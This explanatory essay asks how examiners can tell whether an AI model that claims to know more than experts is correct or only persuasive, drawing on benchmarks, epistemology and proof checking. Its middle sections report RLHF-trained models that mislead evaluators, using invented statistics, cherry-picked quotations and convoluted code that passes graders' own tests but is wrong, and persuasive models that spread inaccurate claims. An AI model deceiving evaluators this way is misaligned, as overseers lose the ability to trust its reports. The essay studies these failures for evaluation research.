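# Testing whether a model that claims to know more than experts is correct or only persuasive

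## Why can experts not settle whether a model is better than they are?

An above-expert claim is a claim that an AI model is right on questions where the best available human experts are wrong or have no answer. People usually check a specialist answer by showing it to specialists, but here the model allegedly knows more than they do. They may approve an answer because it is correct, meaning that it agrees with the facts, or only because it is persuasive, meaning that it tends to win acceptance from evaluators whether or not it is true. Telling the two apart requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone has established without relying on the model's argument for it. Where nobody has ground truth, expert approval is often the only evidence available, though it is weaker evidence than it looks.

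### What a blind comparison measures

GDPval, OpenAI's test of language models on professional work, collects expert approval with unusual care. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. One task is to write a procedure manual for the concierges of a golf club. For a published set of 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation received the request and its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human professional 47.6% of the time. In a 2026 poster, also titled *GDPval*, the same team reported that the top model won or tied roughly 74% of the time.

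The graders recorded only which piece of work they preferred, which doesn't establish that models now do most of this work better than professionals. They weighed structure, style, format and aesthetics along with correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 led the initial ranking and excelled at document formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was stronger on calculation and following instructions. Graders preferred Claude most often, though it was not among the two models with the fewest accuracy errors. OpenAI also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a longer prompt. The prompt asked for correctness, but most of its text dealt with fonts, page layout and special characters.

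The blinding was also slightly imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name. Two graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. When another group of professionals reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they put the model ahead in 23% of their ratings and judged its work catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis, in about 3%. The headline figure counts a catastrophic loss the same as a loss on formatting.

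The design still makes sense for ordinary professional work, because checking work takes less time than doing it. Graders needed 109 minutes on average to review a deliverable that takes a professional 404 minutes to produce. An accountant can also recognise a reconciliation that is better than her own. The design runs into difficulty when the grader cannot check the answer, or when the whole occupation shares a mistake, because work that corrected the mistake would then look wrong to every grader in the pool.

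Using models as judges instead of professionals does not remove the difficulty. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a model judge to compare AI work on GDPval tasks with the human expert's version. Three such judges agreed with one another between 72.3% and 77.2% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's professionals agreed among themselves, but all three could have been rewarding the same flaws. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of the tasks, found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale, a rating computed from wins and losses. Astra also took about half as many turns per task. Its work may have been worse or only less finished, and the rating does not distinguish between the two.

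### The arithmetic of approval

A small model makes the ambiguity exact. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are correct. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept. The approval rate, the share of all answers that evaluators accept as correct, is then

approval rate = *a* · TPR + (1 − *a*) · FPR

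Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The developer then makes the model's writing more convincing, and evaluators accept 60% of the wrong answers. Approval rises to 70%, although the model is correct no more often than before. Researchers have measured rises of this kind in experiments where they knew the answers. A real improvement could also raise approval to 70%, if the share of correct answers grew from 50% to 75% and evaluators kept their original acceptance rates.

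The two ways of reaching 70% have opposite consequences for anyone who relies on an approved answer. The table adds two cases, also with invented figures, in which the experts are wrong.

| Case | Share correct (*a*) | TPR | FPR | Approval rate | Share of approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% | 67% |
| Model more persuasive | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 70% | 57% |
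| Model more often correct | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 70% | 86% |
| Experts share an error | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 45% | 22% |
| Experts share an error, model mostly right | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 25% | 72% |

In the last two rows, evaluators accept wrong answers more readily than correct ones because the wrong answers match what they already believe, so their approval falls as the model improves. This is unusual for a profession as a whole, but it may happen on exactly the questions where a model claims to know more than experts.

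Solving the equation for *a* gives (approval − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). An examiner who has measured only the approval rate can't calculate *a*, because TPR and FPR are also unknown. Evaluators who accept 70% of all answers, true or false, will approve 70% of the answers from a model that is always right and from one that is always wrong. If the examiner knows that evaluators accept at most a share *f* of wrong answers, then *a* is at least (approval − *f*) / (1 − *f*). With 70% approval, at least two thirds of the answers are correct if *f* is 0.1, but the lower bound is only 25% if *f* is 0.6.

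How often experts accept wrong answers therefore matters a great deal. An examiner can measure that rate in a hidden-answer test, where the examiner knows the correct answer and the evaluator does not. But this test only works on questions that somebody has already settled. To apply the rate to unsettled questions, the examiner has to assume that experts are no easier to fool on those.

Statisticians speak of an identification problem when two different states of the world would produce the same data, so that collecting more of it cannot show which is real. Experts face this problem when they judge a model that claims to know more than they do. If the model contradicts them, they will record an error if they reject its answer and a success if its argument persuades them, whether or not the answer is correct. Hiring a thousand more graders would narrow the margin of error around the approval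 rate, but it would not show how often the model was right.

Giving evaluators an AI assistant does not solve this problem either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) notes that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. This help may well make their judgments more accurate, but an examiner can measure whether it does only where the answers are known.

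### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The problem of judging someone who knows more than the judge is much older than computing. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the question its standard modern form in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice who has no usable opinions of his own in a field and hears two self-declared experts in it contradict each other. Can the novice have good reasons to trust one more than the other while remaining a novice?

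Goldman separates the problem of a novice judging experts from that of experts judging one another. A scientist can rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own. GDPval's graders can do the same, except when the disputed answer is beyond their knowledge or they are wrong about it. In those cases they resemble novices, whatever their qualifications.

Goldman lists five possible sources of evidence for the novice: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who rate expertise (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

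Arguments are of limited help to a novice because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the field and whose truth the novice cannot assess. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman regards this sign as delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed through "stylistic polish". The sign is weaker still with a language model, because such systems produce fluent text on any subject, even when they are mistaken.

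Agreement raises a subtler issue, which Goldman treats with probability theory. Let H be the disputed claim. The weight of one expert's belief in H depends on a quotient: the probability that she would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that she would believe it if it were false. For an expert who is evaluating a model's answer, these two probabilities are the TPR and the FPR. With the starting figures above, her acceptance doubles the odds that the answer is correct (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). A second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by another quotient:

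P(second believes H, given that the first does and H is true) / P(second believes H, given that the first does and H is false)

If the second expert blindly follows the first, both probabilities are 1, so their quotient is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he follows her only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. For his opinion to count separately, he needs his own way of reaching the answer, such as an independent experiment or objections that she never considered.

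In *When experts disagree*, David Coady disputes the general principle, arguing that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. Even if Coady is right, Goldman's calculation describes a real danger for a panel of experts who all read the same argument from the same model. Though they may never have met, a flaw subtle enough to escape one of them is likely to escape the next, so ten acceptances would be worth far less than ten independent confirmations.

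Credentials also rest on agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered what those authorities consider fundamental. They can hardly certify that someone is right where they themselves are wrong. As an example of how interests may bias a source, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. AI companies that publish scores for their own models have a comparable interest, although a competitor's model came out on top in OpenAI's first GDPval results. Evidence of bias can lower a novice's trust in a source, but finding no bias doesn't show him that the source knows more than anyone else.

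Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. To use them, a novice must know which of an expert's past answers were right, and Goldman argues that he can sometimes find out later. Whether a statement is esoteric (only specialists can check it) or exoteric (a novice can check it too) depends on the position from which it is judged, and that position can change with time. For example, in the year 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees that the same person has repeatedly been right about statements of this kind can infer that she has some way of knowing that he lacks, even if he doesn't understand it.

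Luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks the medicine that works has chosen from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon could have chosen from an unlimited number of wrong procedures. Novices can check repairs as well as predictions, since the owner of a broken air conditioner can hear that it runs again. Of the five sources, only a track record can show a novice that an expert was wrong without another expert to interpret the result. How long a record has to be, and what it supports beyond the questions in it, are questions for the theory of track records. Goldman admits that novices seldom have such a record at hand. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to collect one on each expert witness.

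### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Some fields may produce no result that outsiders can check, as they can check a predicted eclipse. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen (2020) calls a field obvious if outsiders can recognise success in at least some of its results, and subtle if they cannot. Axe-throwing and car repair are obvious. Particle physics is plausibly subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it and outsiders can see that reactors run, which gives them a reason to trust the physics. Nguyen calls a subtle field without any such link a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. He considers morality and aesthetics the likeliest examples, and philosophy a possible one. High finance before the mortgage crash came close enough for a while that he suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for it.

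Nguyen examines a puzzle almost identical to the problem of testing a model that claims to know more than experts. Suppose I can judge other people's expertise in a subject only by how far they agree with me. I must then count every disagreement against them, so it seems that I could recognise an equal but never a superior.

Nguyen rejects the conclusion. He describes an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered judgements with new arguments, which on reflection he usually finds better than his own. He also describes a friend who points out features of artworks that he had overlooked but can then see for himself. In such cases the two people agree only at the end, and how they came to agree is evidence that the other person has more expertise than he does.

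This is the best case for letting experts judge a system that surpasses them, and mathematicians or lawyers who change their minds after reading a model's argument could appeal to it. But, as Nguyen himself stresses, a person who finds an adviser's arguments better is relying on his own ability to rate arguments. If that ability is sound, it will lead him to good advisers who improve it further, but if it is badly off, he will pick bad advisers, find them convincing, and drift further from the truth without being lazy or dishonest. Nguyen calls this second case a runaway echo chamber. Being corrected and being misled feel the same to the person inside, so an expert who has come round to the model's view cannot tell from her own conviction whether she has added to the TPR or to the FPR in the approval formula.

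It is also hard to establish what Nguyen calls a public license on an island, meaning a method of rating experts that all sides accept. For example, two people with different moral outlooks will choose different moral authorities, and neither can show the other an independent check. A benchmark is meant to be a kind of public license, but on an island its scores would depend on who chose the graders.

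Nguyen thinks that novices can tell real experts from impostors outside the islands. Neil Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) gives reasons to doubt even that, though its target is Goldman. Levy accepts that criteria like Goldman's distinguish good experts from bad ones, but he objects that applying them well takes the expertise that novices lack. In debates about climate change, he writes, a well-prepared industry advocate should outshine a real scientist every time, unless the scientist is also a skilled debater. Judging whether a scientific consensus is independent enough to count requires detailed knowledge of who properly relies on whom in that field. Novices who use the criteria therefore only extend trust they already have to new people and new claims, and if the original trust was misplaced, the new trust will be too.

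Levy's objection is strong against argument and agreement, which are what an expert panel provides when it approves a model's answer. It is weaker when the evidence is an event that anyone can observe. A person who trusts no astronomer can still see the sky go dark during a predicted eclipse. But deciding which past predictions are relevant to a new question requires some of the judgement that Levy worries about.

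### Three things a test might certify

People who say a model has proved better than the experts may be making any of three different claims, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

The claim that a model is better than experts may mean that a particular answer is right. A later event or a formal proof can show this. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language that lets a small program check every step. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's general reliability, since even a model that is usually wrong can produce a valid proof.

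The claim that a model is better than experts may mean that it is more accurate on a class of questions. Testing this requires a sample of questions from the class, ground truth for each one, and answers from both the experts and the model. If the sample is random and the model gets 90 of 100 questions right where the experts get 70, that is good evidence that the model is more accurate on the class. However, it only supports odds of about nine to one that a single new answer from the model is right, and the model's answers may well be less reliable than average when they contradict the experts. GDPval has the questions and both sets of answers, but it uses a third professional's preference instead of ground truth.

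The claim that a model is more accurate than experts may also refer to questions that nobody can check. No test can score the model's answers to these questions, so all the evidence has to come from questions people can check. That evidence supports the claim only if whatever makes the model accurate on checkable questions also applies to the others. This may be true, but checkable questions are not a random sample. Some are checkable because the answer arrives soon, others because a program can test it or because somebody paid for the experiment. Developers can also train models on exactly these questions, since they have answers to train on. A model could therefore surpass every expert on the checkable questions in a field and be no better than they are, or worse, on the rest.

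## Can a model win more approval without being right more often?

When the correct answers are already known, an examiner can score approval and correctness separately and see whether they rise together. In the original experiment of this kind, training increased the share of the model's answers that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the model was right hardly more often than before. Critics have since found faults in the training that probably enlarged the effect. Studies of political persuasion suggest something similar, but they mostly measure whether people changed their minds.

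### How a hidden-answer test works

In a hidden-answer test, the examiner starts with questions that have known answers. These may come from careful readers who had unlimited time, in a reading test, or from a large set of test cases that every correct program must pass, in a programming test. The model answers each question and usually argues for its answer. Evaluators see the question and the model's work but not the known answer, and they have a few minutes to decide whether the model is right. The examiner then records whether each answer was correct and whether the evaluator accepted it.

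The time limit of a few minutes makes evaluators rely partly on how convincing an answer looks, as an expert must when a question is beyond her. If they could check everything at leisure, they would accept most correct answers and reject most wrong ones, which would leave little to measure. The time limit imitates the expert's situation imperfectly, because many of these evaluators could probably find the answer themselves with another hour, while an expert judging a claim beyond her knowledge may never find it.

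Examiners learn most by having the same pool of people judge two versions of a model, from before and after a change in training. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, the change has made the model more persuasive. Examiners can also compare the false positive rates, which measure how often the judges approve wrong answers.

### Training a model on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied this test to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most popular method of refining a language model after its initial training. People rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

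The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). The researchers kept two choices for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct choice. The model picked a choice and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which choice was right.

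The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 test cases each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test case for its problem. The evaluators were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own test cases and run the code.

Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct judgements, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice. They used a five-step scale from 0% to 100% to rate their confidence that the model was right, and the researchers counted any rating above 50% as approval. Each task had a sample of 250 questions. The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which were small even for 2024.

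For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's judgements of arguments about reading questions. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first observed their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple test cases per program. They then rewarded any program that passed the two easiest test cases. This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, better than actual correctness did (0.49) and nearly as well as two evaluators correlated with each other (0.63).

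| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest test cases | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three runs. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. With the general reward, they accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers. The researchers calculated this false positive rate only on questions the model answered wrongly both before and after training, so it was not high merely because the trained model failed on questions where wrong answers were more tempting.

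The evaluators did not become careless. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more test cases, but still made more mistakes. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading runs and for 90% in the programming run, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming evidence is weaker because it comes from ten people and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

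### What the misleading answers looked like

The untrained reading model often made obvious errors, such as starting an argument for choice A and ending it in favour of choice B, or offering evidence unrelated to the question. The trained model wrote more consistent arguments and fabricated more convincing evidence. On a question about what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would achieve, it supported the wrong answer with quotations full of invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. In other answers, it used real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice. An evaluator could find these hard to refute even after looking them up.

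Wrong programs became harder to catch for different reasons. The trained model's code had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on three to five test cases of their own. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. On one problem, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but it passed just 26.8% of the official test cases, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

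Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe of this kind had been nearly perfect at spotting programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from the RLHF run.

In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded the model for correctness, meaning the right choice in the reading task or a program that passed every test case. On a sample of 160 questions, the model was right more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main runs. This reward did not encourage good explanations, so the reading arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A panel judging by approval alone would have concluded that the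 main runs improved the model more, although only the comparison run made it right more often.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the original code, reran part of the experiment, and found that the reward models received the question, the two choices and the argument, but not the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

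The model in training was at a similar disadvantage because the code cut off the passages so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers. If a model cannot find the right answer and its reward does not depend on finding it, it can increase that reward only by sounding more plausible.

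Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they went back to partial passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, as in the original setup, which suggests that the original result is fragile. They reran only the reading task with the general reward, and they did not repeat the human evaluations.

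According to the critics, Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything either. That reasonably describes hurried evaluators, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention these restrictions, so a reader would assume its training was standard. The programming run had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

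These faults weaken the experiment's evidence about RLHF more than its evidence about the evaluators, who had the complete passages and still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers, however the model came to write that way. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in production systems. But they doubt that the effect is this large when the model can answer correctly and the reward can be based on whether it does.

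When a model claims to know more than experts, the reward model often can't identify a correct answer. If no rater knows the answer, the reward model is in much the same position as one that wasn't given the passage in a reading experiment. But the model being trained supposedly has the answer, which the model in the original run could not have had. The closest reading experiment would give the full passage to the model but not to the reward model. Chandna and colleagues either gave the full passage to both or withheld it from both, so they didn't test that case.

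The evaluators in the original experiment were also not leading experts, and Wen and colleagues did not test how the results change with skill. Specialists would probably catch more errors, but they still miss many. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They may have been undecided about some of the other planted errors rather than believing them. After seeing the system's ratings, the experts revised 21% of their own where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. Nobody had trained the system to get these errors past experts, so experts may do worse with a model whose training rewarded approval.

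### Persuasion studies that also checked accuracy

The models in those experiments were small. Researchers have also tested whether much larger models can change people's political opinions, and two of these studies checked whether the models' claims were accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their average opinion with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

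The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, using a version of GPT-4o with web search. On a sample, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate.

What made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Compared with other instructions, it raised the number of checkable claims that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than ten to more than 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Using a reward model to pick the replies most likely to change opinions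 made smaller open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate.

The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect. The models persuaded people with large amounts of information, some of it wrong, and the errors did little to make them less persuasive.

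The follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

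The models' advantage came from how much information they could provide. A model wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Models held to human length and speed made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

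Participants hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so persuasive models are not always inaccurate. Among people who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

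Both studies measured changes of opinion and the accuracy of individual claims. They did not measure whether people ended up closer to the truth, because there is no established correct answer against which to score a policy stance. A person who changes her mind about a tax may have moved towards a better view or a worse one, and an argument that uses accurate claims can still support a bad policy. The results therefore don't provide a false positive rate.

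These findings are also about the general public. The "expert humans" in the 2026 title are experts at persuading, not on the issues they argued about. The models' advantage over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). How large it would be for a specialist judging a claim in her own field is unknown.

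### Whether the rate carries over to harder questions

A hidden-answer test can measure how often a particular group of evaluators accepts wrong answers from one model on one set of questions. The rate may differ for a newer model or harder questions.

In the study by Wen and colleagues, programmers from the same pool, working under the same time limit, accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before its training and 47.9% after. An examiner who had measured this rate only on the earlier version would have greatly underestimated it for the later one, so each new model needs its own test.

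Harder questions are a bigger problem, because the test cannot include the unsettled ones. Evidence from AI judges suggests that false positives can rise quickly once the evaluator can no longer see the deciding evidence. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether another model has completed a task on a computer. Their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on tasks longer than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots could not confirm that the whole task was complete. Human experts may not behave the same way, but they too sometimes have to judge a long argument from the parts they can follow.

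The rate could also fall. The programmers who accepted wrong programs after training mostly reported 75% confidence rather than 100%, perhaps because they knew the problems were difficult. Experts who know a question is beyond them may be even more cautious. But general caution makes them reject correct answers too, so their approval would not become a better guide to which answers are right.

Approval would be less trustworthy on harder questions even if evaluators' false positive rate stayed constant, because fewer of the model's answers would be correct. Suppose that evaluators accept every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are correct, about 17% of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 64% if only a tenth of the model's answers are correct.

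*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in answers to mathematical problems marked by an automatic checker. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts a model had needed before the checker passed one of its answers. Human experts then re-marked a sample of the passed answers. They found that 28% were wrong among the problems that had taken the fewest attempts, compared with 49% among those that had taken the most.

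## What does an answer key or a machine-checked proof establish?

Hidden-answer tests use known answers to find out how easily people accept wrong ones. An examiner can also compare the model's answers with the known ones directly, without asking people to judge them. In mathematics, a computer program can check the argument as well. In November 2026, several such programs accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, although nobody fully understood the proof. Persuasion has little effect on either kind of test, but people write the answer keys and the statements that the programs check, and they can make mistakes.

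### Scoring against a key that contains mistakes

An answer key holds one accepted answer to each question, usually a number, a letter or a short phrase, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match. This equals the share of correct answers only if the key has no mistakes. Suppose that the key is right on 95% of the questions and the model on 99%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong, and that the two never give the same wrong answer. The model then matches the key only where both are right:

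score = 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. A perfect model would score 95%. A model that had learned the key-writers' mistakes along with their knowledge would score 100% and rank above the perfect model, although only 95% of its answers would be correct. This can happen without cheating, because models learn from the same textbooks as the people who write the questions and may pick up the same misconceptions.

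The table applies this key to 1,000 questions and compares the 99% model with a weaker one.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 940.5 |
| Model right, key wrong | 40 | 49.5 |
| Key right, model wrong | 190 | 9.5 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 10 | 0.5 |
| Score | 76% | 94% |
| Share of the model's "errors" that are really correct answers | 17% | 83% |

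The key is usually right when the weaker model disagrees with it, but when the stronger model disagrees, the model is right about five times in six. The examiner marks the stronger model wrong every time. If leading experts wrote the key, the correct answers marked wrong are the above-expert claims that the test was supposed to detect.

Real keys can have far more mistakes than this one. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Some of the errors may have been in the questions, but if all of them had been wrong answers, a perfect model would have scored 58% before the correction. The research laboratory FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions from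 many subjects. Reviewers for the exam's own organisers arrived at a lower figure, disagreeing with about 18% of the answers in a similar group of questions.

Difficult questions have more errors partly because few people can check them. The way organisers choose questions can also raise the error rate. Humanity's Last Exam first tried each question on leading models and rejected the ones the models could answer. If an organiser did this with the weaker model in the table, 240 of the 1,000 questions would remain, and the key would be wrong on 50 of them. The error rate would rise from 5% to 21% because a wrong key makes a question look hard.

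### Who settles a disputed answer

Examiners often find mistakes in a key when several strong models agree on a different answer. They can ask the question's author or another specialist to recheck the answer, then correct the key, or reword or drop the question. But if the specialist decides by reading the model's argument, the examiner is again measuring the specialist's approval.

The damage can be large. Suppose reviewers look at every disagreement with the weaker model and accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, as the evaluators did in the earlier approval example. They correct 32 errors in the key but replace 76 correct entries with wrong ones. In another four cases, they replace one wrong answer with another. The model's score rises from 76% to 87%, while the key's accuracy falls from 95% to 91%. Anyone who saw only the new score would think errors in the old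 key had been lowering the model's score.

A careful examiner would have somebody solve the question again without seeing the model's answer or the key's. Some answers can also be checked without relying on an argument, such as by putting a solution back into an equation or running a program. The examiner should also recheck some questions on which the model and the key agree, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it, and cannot find mistakes that the two share.

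Even a flawless answer key contains only what somebody already knows. If the answer came from a later experiment, or from a person who built the question backwards from its solution, the key can show that a model beats other experts. But an open problem has no key, and sometimes a key would be of little use anyway. Mathematicians have assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so anyone could guess the expected answer. They lack a proof, and an examiner would have to check the argument to test one.

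### How a program checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013, initially to verify that software works as intended. In Lean, a mathematical statement describes a kind of object, and a proof is code that constructs an object of that kind. For example, to prove that every whole number has a certain property, an author writes a function that takes any whole number and returns a proof that it has the property. If the function leaves out a case or returns a proof of something else, Lean reports an error.

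The checking happens in two stages, which the Spanish technology site Xataka compares to bookkeeping and auditing in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. A large program, the elaborator, expands the author's shortcuts into a long chain of elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step against a few fixed rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) describe this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a language model or a random generator wrote the proof.

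Persuasive writing therefore doesn't help a proof pass. The kernel never receives the explanatory comments, and it rejects gaps that every specialist would overlook as well as obvious ones. In the approval formula, the false positive rate is close to zero and does not rise as the author becomes more convincing. A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance, because the kernel also rejects a correct proof that leaves out one routine step. Most correct proofs in journals have no Lean version.

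Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat objects as equal when they differ only in a way the mathematician has chosen to ignore, as 1:00 and 13:00 do on a 12-hour clock. Authors can also add their own axioms, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for missing proofs. A simple command lists every axiom and placeholder a theorem depends on.

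A block of Lean code is therefore not enough to support a claim. In its guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community asks authors whether their whole project compiles without errors, whether that includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only the standard axioms. Lean can also run ordinary programs, so malicious code anywhere in the project or in Lean itself can spoil the verification, as cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned. Anyone checking the proof can avoid this by exporting its elementary steps to a plain data file and examining that file with separate software.

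### The Riemann hypothesis proof

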